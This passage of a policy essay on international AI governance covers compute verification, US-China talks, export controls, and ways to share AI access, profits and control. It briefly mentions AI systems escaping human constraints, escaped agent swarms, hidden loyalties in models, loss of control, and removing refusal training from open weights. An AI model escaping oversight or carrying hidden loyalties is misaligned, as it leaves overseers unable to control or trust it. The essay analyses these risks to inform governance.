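The registry would be much less useful for chips sold before it began or made by a country in an undeclared factory. Millions of AI chips are already in use, so the first inventory would be the hardest.

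Because a chip's location doesn't show what it is being used for, states would also have to report their large data centres and admit inspectors. A developer could save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training, together with the data and code used. An inspector would pick one interval at random, repeat that part of the training, and check that it produced the next saved copy. This could confirm that a reported run took place as described and used as much compute as the developer said. Inspectors would then notice any large amount of computing that the reported runs didn't explain.

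However, an inspector with access to code and weights could also steal them. IFP therefore recommends that the US government and industry build a data centre designed from the start for verification, set up hardware test beds and offer prizes for better methods. The aim is for a machine that both sides trust to do the checking and report only whether the developer had followed the rules. Embedded evaluators could supplement these checks, but few governments would give a rival's citizens the access that Anthropic gives METR.

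On-chip mechanisms would build part of the inspection into the hardware. For example, a trusted server could send a chip a coded message and time the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Other designs would record which program a chip had run, or prevent it from joining a large cluster without a licence. None of this works on older chips that lack these features, and a state that possesses a chip might learn to defeat them.

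The buyer also has to trust that the seller hasn't added anything else. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shut-off functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied the chip had any. A mechanism that both countries could inspect would be more acceptable than one designed by an American company under an American law.

Unlike measurements of power use, whistleblowers can reveal a project's purpose. Their usefulness depends heavily on how many people know the secret. If each of 1,000 employees independently had a 0.2% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 86%. If AI agents did most of the work and only 20 people knew, it would fall to about 4%. Automating research would therefore weaken this check while making violations more valuable.

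Whistleblowing would be a weaker check on China than on the United States. American employees have described unreleased models to reporters, and IFP wants Congress to protect such employees by law. A Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret project could expect prison. The United States would therefore have to rely more on spying, and IFP recommends that U.S. intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute without China's cooperation.

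| Method | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chips missing from their declared place | Unregistered chips, and what any chip is used for |
| Reports and inspections | Unexplained large runs at declared sites | Undeclared sites |
| On-chip mechanisms | Moved chips and unlicensed large clusters | Older, foreign or altered chips |
| Satellites and power records | Large undeclared data centres | Small sites, and the purpose of large ones |
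| Whistleblowers | Purpose and deliberate deception | Projects with few staff or badly frightened ones |

### Research that is too small to see

All five methods are weak at detecting small-scale research on algorithms. A thousand chips use no more power than a large office building, and researchers can test many ideas on fewer.

MIRI's limit of 16 H100s shows how strict a treaty would have to be. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 16 of them could do about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year, so an unmonitored cluster of the largest permitted size would need five years to reach the treaty's training limit. The chip limit looks safe with today's methods, but if someone found methods a hundred times as efficient, one year on the same 16 chips would achieve as much as the original training of GPT-4.

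How well verification would work depends on how much compute useful experiments need. Inspectors who watch the large data centres will see most of the important research if experiments need nearly as much compute as a real training run, but will miss it if small experiments are enough. A software intelligence explosion is also most likely in the second case, which is when verification is most needed.

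Inspectors can partly address the problem of secret algorithms by monitoring chips, because an algorithm gives its owner little power until it runs on a great many of them. A state could still make discoveries in secret, then leave the agreement and apply them to all its chips at once, which nuclear negotiators call breakout. The other side would have about as much warning as it takes to train a new model, perhaps three months today and less with the better algorithm.

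Scher and colleagues propose closing the gap by banning the research itself. A ban would deter open work, because people couldn't publish their results, recruit students or raise money for it. It would probably work less well against a determined government. Enforcing it would also require monitoring what scientists read, write and run on fairly ordinary computers. Officials could easily abuse that power, so a treaty meant to keep AI from concentrating power would need safeguards against concentrating power itself.

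### Washington and Beijing

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the two governments also plan a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, and that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

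An incident channel could prevent a disaster without limiting anyone's research. A country under attack from an escaped swarm of agents would otherwise have trouble telling an accident from an act of war, and such an attack is not far-fetched after the Hugging Face hack. The channel may also give officials practice in exchanging facts that each side would prefer to hide, which they would have to do constantly under a speed limit.

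The agenda grew slightly in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails". They discussed superintelligence but not what the word means. Exchanging test methods would be a modest start on the middle level of agreement, though the speed limit is still a long way off.

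Chinese leaders seem more willing to discuss the danger in public. In *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026), an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, the party warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence*, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay doesn't commit China to a policy, and a country that is behind in AI has an obvious interest in persuading the leading country to slow down, but Chinese officials who want an agreement can now cite the party's own journal.

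Trump has been less consistent. In September he called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, 2026). By early November he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, 2026). On the day of the Shenzhen meeting he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026). The condition he set in early November is close to Amodei's, and an agreement that bound both countries could in principle satisfy it.

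### Export controls as a source of time

The United States also tightened its chip controls just before the Shenzhen summit. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, so they didn't have to import them. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, advanced chips need a licence if they go into data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

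In the lead-time formula, export controls reduce the follower's speed. If the follower advances at a fraction f of the leader's old speed, the lead lasts

L / (f − s)

months. With a six-month lead and the leader at half speed, cutting the follower to three-quarters speed stretches the lead from one year to two. If the follower also falls to half speed, the lead never runs out.

Controls on that scale are conceivable. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all its foreign chips. That would put f at about one half if each release brought the same improvement as before, though Moonshot might make bigger improvements less often. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*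 estimates that American compute is about ten times China's and growing, so the United States has a large advantage to protect.

Amodei therefore wants to negotiate with China while "holding the line on export controls". Anthropic's essay on two scenarios for 2028 argues that democracies already have the compute they need to lead and should mainly avoid squandering that advantage. To gain time and bargaining power, IFP would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking machines and help companies stop Chinese developers from distilling their models. Anthropic competes with the companies these controls hold back, so its support alone is weak evidence for them, but its motives don't affect the arithmetic.

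### Export controls as a source of concentration

The calculation depends on the leader slowing down. If American companies continue at full speed while Chinese companies fall to three-quarters speed, the gap grows by three months' worth of progress every year. The controls then provide no extra time for safety and only strengthen the leader. Washington has tightened the controls but has not adopted a speed limit, so this is mostly their effect at present.

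Other countries also lose, because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Slowing Moonshot and DeepSeek would lengthen the open-weight lag for a university in Brazil as much as for one in Shanghai. The United States can also restrict the models themselves. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two most recent frontier models. An ally whose hospitals or banks relied on one of those models would have had little say in the decision.

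The controls may also make an agreement harder to reach. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, argues that American efforts to slow China risk provoking a conflict and wrecking progress towards a global safety framework. Beijing has started to treat safety as part of its rivalry with the United States. The Star reports that in September a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI, and singled out Anthropic. Being unable to buy chips also gives China more reason to make its own, in factories that no American registry covers.

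Dropping the export controls wouldn't spread capability very far either. It would mostly help a few large Chinese companies, and the Chinese state is no more likely than the American one to share control with countries such as Brazil. The controls may be more useful as something to trade. The United States could license more chips for Chinese data centres that accept a registry, inspections and a shared speed limit, and accept the same checks at home. China would gain compute, and both sides could see how it was used. The offer will lose value as Huawei's chips improve, so the United States probably has more to bargain with now than it will later.

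## Sharing access, profits and control

Access to AI models, the profits from them and control over their development can each be shared without sharing the others. Licensing more chips to Chinese data centres would help a second country build frontier models, but it would not give a hospital in Brazil guaranteed use of those models, a share of the profits or a vote on what their developers do next. An open-weight release shares access, but not the developer's revenue or a say over its next model. A tax on an AI monopoly could share its income and still leave the company free to cut off anyone's access. A government with a "golden share", which lets its holder veto certain decisions, can control a company without sharing the profits or the product with anybody.

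### Access to models and computers

Publishing a model's weights shares access to it more completely than any other method, because nobody can take the weights back. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, and users abroad lost a service. They would have kept any model whose weights they had already downloaded. This permanence is also the main objection to open weights. A developer can train a model to refuse to help with a biological weapon, but anyone with the weights can train it again to comply.

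A delay before publication helps with some dangers more than others. Six months might give defenders time to repair flawed software, but not to prepare for a new disease. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks because attackers have a strong advantage in biology. A sensible rule would therefore test for each danger separately instead of setting one waiting time for every model.

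Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests a narrower kind of sharing, in which the leading developer would have to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people can. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If the leader's effective compute grows tenfold in a year, rivals can buy models that are about a year old, and if it grows tenfold in a month, they can buy models that are about a month old. The rule would therefore keep limiting the capability gap as progress sped up, unlike a fixed six-month delay.

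Weights are of little use without chips, so researchers also need public computers, which Konwinski's proposed research commons would provide. Konwinski compares AI with the internet, whose designers kept its protocols open so that entrepreneurs could build on them without permission. But a protocol costs almost nothing to copy, while training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, as Konwinski acknowledges.

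Existing national programmes are far smaller than that. The permanent American research resource has a $35 million operating centre. Britain's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100. By the end of that year, OpenAI was using about 320 times as much computing power. The British government plans to expand its public AI computing at least twentyfold by 2030, but even twenty Isambards would have only about 6% of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Machines of this size let academics study open-weight models and test safety methods on them, but are too small for training a competing model.

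A country without many chips could seek a guarantee of service instead. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill proposes such a guarantee for countries that agree not to train frontier models. They would get cheap but restricted access to a joint project's models, the right to trade in AI products, a share of the project's equity, and a promise that its members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to deny chips to adversaries and spread AI's benefits among its members, for example by harmonising their rules for approving AI-designed drugs. Both proposals use access as a reward for good behaviour, so access would last only as long as the members chose to grant it. A small country could protect itself somewhat by keeping open-weight models on its own computers as a fallback.

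Access also affects the balance of power within a country. Amodei proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. OpenAI goes further in an April 2026 policy paper that, according to The Decoder, puts access to AI on a par with literacy or electricity. Governments made electricity nearly universal partly by requiring monopoly suppliers to serve everyone in their area at regulated prices. They could impose the same duty on an AI company that had no comparable rival.

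### The Windfall Clause

*Democratising AI* (2023) treats sharing profits as a separate goal from sharing use, partly because AI systems learn from centuries of other people's work. One method is the Windfall Clause, a company's binding promise to give away part of any extreme profits it later earns. In *The Windfall Clause* (2019), O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues proposed a scale similar to income tax brackets, but based on the company's profit as a share of world output.

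| Part of the year's profit, as a share of world output | Share of that part the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2,412 billion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

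Under the scale, companies would owe very little below that level. If world output is $120 trillion, a company that made $1 trillion a year in profit would owe 1% of $880 billion, or $8.8 billion, and its owners would keep more than 99% of the profit.

Companies have more reason to sign while extreme profits still look unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching the profit level in their example, and estimated the promise's expected cost at about $650 million in present value. That was only about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. The low probability also makes the promise easier to defend legally, because American courts judge a board's decision by what the board could have known at the time. For instance, Facebook's 2005 stock options for Mark Zuckerberg were reasonable pay for running a small company, although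 they eventually brought him more than $5 billion.

This argument is weaker in 2026, and the cheapest time to sign has probably passed. A company with a 20% chance of such profits would give up at least twenty times as much by signing, and its shareholders could reasonably complain.

The clause has two advantages over a tax. It needs the agreement of one company instead of a majority in a legislature, and its payments can go to people in any country. Its greatest weakness may be that it depends on reported profit. A company racing its competitors would spend nearly all its revenue on chips and research, so it could owe nothing during the years when its power grew fastest. O'Keefe and colleagues also worried about strategic accounting, and thought careful drafting could prevent only some of it.

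### Taxes, accounts and public funds

A government does not have to wait for companies to volunteer, and it may need new revenue anyway. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines what would happen to US federal debt if AI displaced workers or moved income from labour to capital. Most federal revenue comes from taxes on personal income and payrolls, so revenue could fall behind even while the economy grew.

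The choice of tax affects concentration. Gizmodo quotes a list of possible revenue sources that Anthropic is studying for a period of extreme unemployment, including levies on AI use measured by tokens, compute or revenue. A levy on revenue or on tokens sold to customers would leave internal deployment untaxed, which would give a company another reason to keep its best model to itself. A levy on compute would also cover internal research. Amodei has also suggested a higher capital gains tax, but American investors generally pay that tax only when they sell, so founders could keep their wealth and voting power by holding on to their shares.

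Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) proposes to start sharing ownership while unemployment is still about 5%. Every American would eventually have an investment account, which could hold shares in AI companies and help pay for retraining or moving to a new job. The accounts would need time to grow, since $1,000 earning 7% a year becomes about $1,225 after three years and about $3,900 after 20. Anthropic concedes that the accounts could not compensate people who permanently lose their jobs in the near future, and would combine them with better unemployment insurance.

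A public wealth fund holds investments on behalf of all citizens. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes such a fund, which would pay citizens directly from AI-driven growth. It also proposes higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on income from AI. OpenAI calls these proposals "early and exploratory", and Altman called them a starting point, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

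In June the idea attracted support from opposite ends of American politics. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a version in which OpenAI would donate shares to the government, while Anthropic stayed out. Trump told reporters that "the public will become very rich" if companies gave something back (Fortune, 2026). Senator Sanders introduced a bill that would go much further, imposing a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and putting that stock into a public fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) adds that the fund would pay dividends and help finance housing and other public needs.

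The Associated Press put Anthropic's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its shares began trading on 19 November. The bill would give the fund half of that, $875 billion, or roughly $2,600 for each of 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 4% of that a year, each American would get about $100, and people outside the United States would get nothing. Several other companies would contribute too, but the payments could replace a wage only if AI companies became many times as valuable as they are now.

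If the fund held ordinary shares, which carry votes, whoever managed them would have half the votes at every leading AI company. The bill would then shift control to the federal government as well as income to the public. Congress could avoid this by giving the fund non-voting shares or letting citizens direct its votes.

### Whether the promises would hold

A promise to share future profits is worth little unless somebody can enforce it when the profits arrive. In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and assigned anything beyond that to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap in a restructuring in October 2025, before it had to pay anything under that promise, and the non-profit received about a quarter of the shares instead. Two state attorneys general limited OpenAI's freedom by negotiating over the terms, but the company was still able to replace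 its promise, even though it was far from dominant.

It would be harder to make a dominant company keep its commitments. Courts can enforce a contract because the state can seize a company's bank accounts and data centres if the company refuses to pay. That threat is serious for OpenAI or Anthropic today, but it would be much weaker against a company whose models ran the banks, the tax office and the police's computers.

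States have also broken promises once what they had promised became more valuable, and the weaker side could do little about it. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, recalls that Britain and the United States agreed during the Second World War to continue their atomic cooperation after it. Congress cut Britain off in 1946, once the bomb worked, and Britain had to recreate the technology at great expense. The 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux, but the US army seized them within a decade, after prospectors found gold. The Supreme Court awarded compensation in 1980.

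Transferring assets now is therefore safer than promising to share them later. A foreign government that already has chips and weights on its own territory can keep using them whatever the leader decides. Shares are less secure, because a board can decline to pay dividends, but their owners have a legal claim before any windfall arrives.

### Three models of shared control

Proposals for sharing decisions about AI usually copy an existing institution. The table compares the main models, using the rules of the original CERN and Intelsat.

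| | Joint laboratory (CERN) | Shared enterprise (Intelsat) | Open Global Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | Member states | Member states, which invest and receive returns | Anyone who buys shares, including governments |
| Who votes | Each state has one vote | States, with votes weighted by their use of the system | Shareholders, with more votes for some classes of share |
| Who may leave | Any state that gives notice | Any state that gives notice | Any shareholder, by selling |
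| What restrains the leading member | Equal votes | Supermajorities for important decisions | Property law, foreign investors and assets abroad |

According to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, twelve countries founded CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, by a binding treaty because none could match the United States or the Soviet Union alone. Members can leave, as Spain did in 1969 before rejoining in 1983. The think tank Centre for Future Generations proposes a "CERN for AI" run by European states and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Independent expert boards would guide the work, and member countries would keep ultimate control.

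A CERN for AI remains mostly an idea. Il Sole 24 Ore notes that European attempts so far lack a headquarters, a common budget and unified governance. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, supports the idea but concedes that it lacks a detailed plan compatible with the interests of companies and governments. Bostrom adds that, whereas CERN publishes its results, an AI laboratory with staff from many countries would have to stop them from taking its models home. Equal votes would also give the other members little protection if one member hosted most of the computers and decided to seize them.

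Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains how it gave the United States control without making its allies powerless. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5%. Important decisions needed another 12.5% from other members, so some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, such as launches and budgets, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members could not agree within 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely.

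The United States accepted a 40% cap on its votes in 1973, under a permanent satellite agreement that it had promised nine years earlier to negotiate. This is the best evidence that a leader will give up control. But everyone had expected America's technological advantage to shrink, and it had already secured its most important aim, a system that also served poor countries. Owning satellites also did not help it build better ones at an accelerating rate. If its lead in AI were growing, it would have much less reason to keep such a promise.

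MacAskill's draft treaty would set up an AGI project modelled on Intelsat. Its nine founding members would include the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. The United States would have 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and the project would sell the rest. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could usually make them alone. Releasing a model's weights, or setting the principles the AI must follow, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six founders. The United States could veto these decisions but not make them alone.

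Voting rules don't stop a government from sending soldiers to a data centre. MacAskill would therefore put half the data centres outside the United States, give the leaders of every founding country access to a kill switch, and divide the encrypted model weights among the founders so that two thirds would have to cooperate to unlock them. This is the most serious attempt in any of these proposals to restrain the leading member. It is uncertain whether these safeguards would work technically, because a model has to be decrypted to run and the switch would have to work even if engineers with physical control of the machines tried to disable it. Leaving would hurt smaller members, because a country that left and trained its own frontier model would lose its good standing and be unable to trade in AI with the rest.

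Bostrom's Open Global Investment is the closest to the present system. One or more AI companies would sell shares worldwide, and the host government would regulate them but promise not to nationalise them or impose confiscatory taxes. Foreigners, including Chinese investors, could buy shares, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country. Shares may protect foreigners better than a treaty would, because the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property and foreign shareholders can sue for it, whereas Congress can override a treaty with a later law. For further protection, Bostrom would add data centres abroad and perhaps cryptographic keys that let a group of countries, acting together, shut down the American ones.

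He argues that this would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude about 96% of the world's people. He estimates a Gini index (where 0 is perfect equality and 1 is one person having everything) of about 0.96 for a project shared equally among Americans only, and 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership. Both are extremely unequal, and most of the world's poor own no shares.

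Votes could be even more concentrated. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote and others carry 1,000. If founders held 0.5% of all shares, each with 1,000 votes, and every other share had one vote, the founders would have 83% of the votes. Bostrom wants votes to be widely spread, but founders would have to agree to that.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the paper, who had declined an early chance to invest in Anthropic, objected that the model would legitimise an enormous windfall for founders and investors who had increased the danger to everyone. Bostrom replied that governments could still tax the largest gains. That power would be limited, because foreign investors would want protection from measures similar to the one-time tax of half a company's stock in Sanders's bill. A host government that had promised never to take over the company would also have given up one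 of its strongest defences if the company became a threat.

### One project or several?

A joint project might be safer than a race between companies, but it would also concentrate AI capability more than any other proposal would. Forethought has published arguments for and against a joint project.

One safety argument for a single project is that fewer developers means fewer chances of losing control of an AI. If five projects each had an independent 3% chance of losing control, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 14% (1 − 0.97⁵), compared with 3% for a single project. A single project could also pause for safety work without a domestic rival overtaking it, and MacAskill thinks even a few months' pause during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable. He expects democracies in a coalition to demand checks on one another's power, and tentatively considers a joint project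 the best feasible option.

The 2024 analysis reaches the opposite conclusion, also tentatively. A secret loyalty would probably be easier to hide in the models of a single Western project, because fewer independent organisations would have the expertise to expose it. The project would have no Western competitor pushing it to sell its best systems to the public. A government project would also be so close to the president that neither could do much to restrain the other. Its designers could write in safeguards, but Forethought asks what would make the project obey them once it had become extremely powerful, whereas competitors restrain a company even against its will.

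Forethought also doubts some of the safety benefits. Pooling American compute might extend the lead over China, but it could prompt China to merge its own projects and try harder to steal the weights. One set of computers is easier to guard than five but also a more valuable target. Regulation could slow a race between companies without merging them. A merger is also not inevitable, because if AI brings in more than twice what it costs to develop, the market can support at least two developers.

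The disagreement depends largely on which disaster seems more likely. The 2024 analysis puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, but says a much higher figure could justify centralisation. People who think five competing companies would probably lose control of their systems should prefer one project, even a badly governed one, while those who think alignment is manageable should worry more about who would run it.

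Centralising only part of the work might bring much of the benefit. Forethought suggests a project limited to pre-training and safety testing. It would have to share near-frontier models with many private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. The project could then slow progress at the frontier without charging monopoly prices. It would still have the strongest model before anyone else, so its inspectors would have to make sure it didn't use that model for its own purposes.

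### Combining sharing with pacing

Public computers, investment accounts and most taxes could start immediately, whatever the speed of AI research. Under its framework, Anthropic would support rules on how quickly companies replace workers if unemployment reached about 10%, provided that the rules applied to every firm. This kind of pacing would slow the economy's adoption of AI but not research inside the frontier companies, so a leader could keep pulling ahead.

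Large public shareholdings are harder to combine with pacing because they give a government a financial reason to oppose it. If a pause reduced the value of an $875 billion stake by a fifth, the public would lose $175 billion, and voters expecting a dividend would notice the loss. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may want public investment partly as insurance against regulation. A fund that invested in the whole economy would have less incentive to protect AI companies.

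Under the Windfall Clause, a company pays nothing until it has an extraordinary lead in profits, although it has to sign well before then. The clause would do little to discourage racing, since a winner that gave away a tenth of $5 trillion would still have $4.5 trillion.

MacAskill's project needs a decisive lead in capability before it can slow down safely. To get that lead, he would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt, and he accepts that AGI would arrive sooner as a result. In the single-company version of Bostrom's model, the government could similarly create a lead by subsidising the chosen company and holding back its competitors. If China kept up, either plan would speed up the race without providing time to pause.

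With several companies, pacing would not have to wait for a lead. A government could apply the same speed limit to all of them and require the leader to sell the weights of its slightly older models to the others. Followers could then slow down, knowing they could buy a model close to the frontier. However, more organisations would have powerful weights to protect, and inspectors would have to watch them all.
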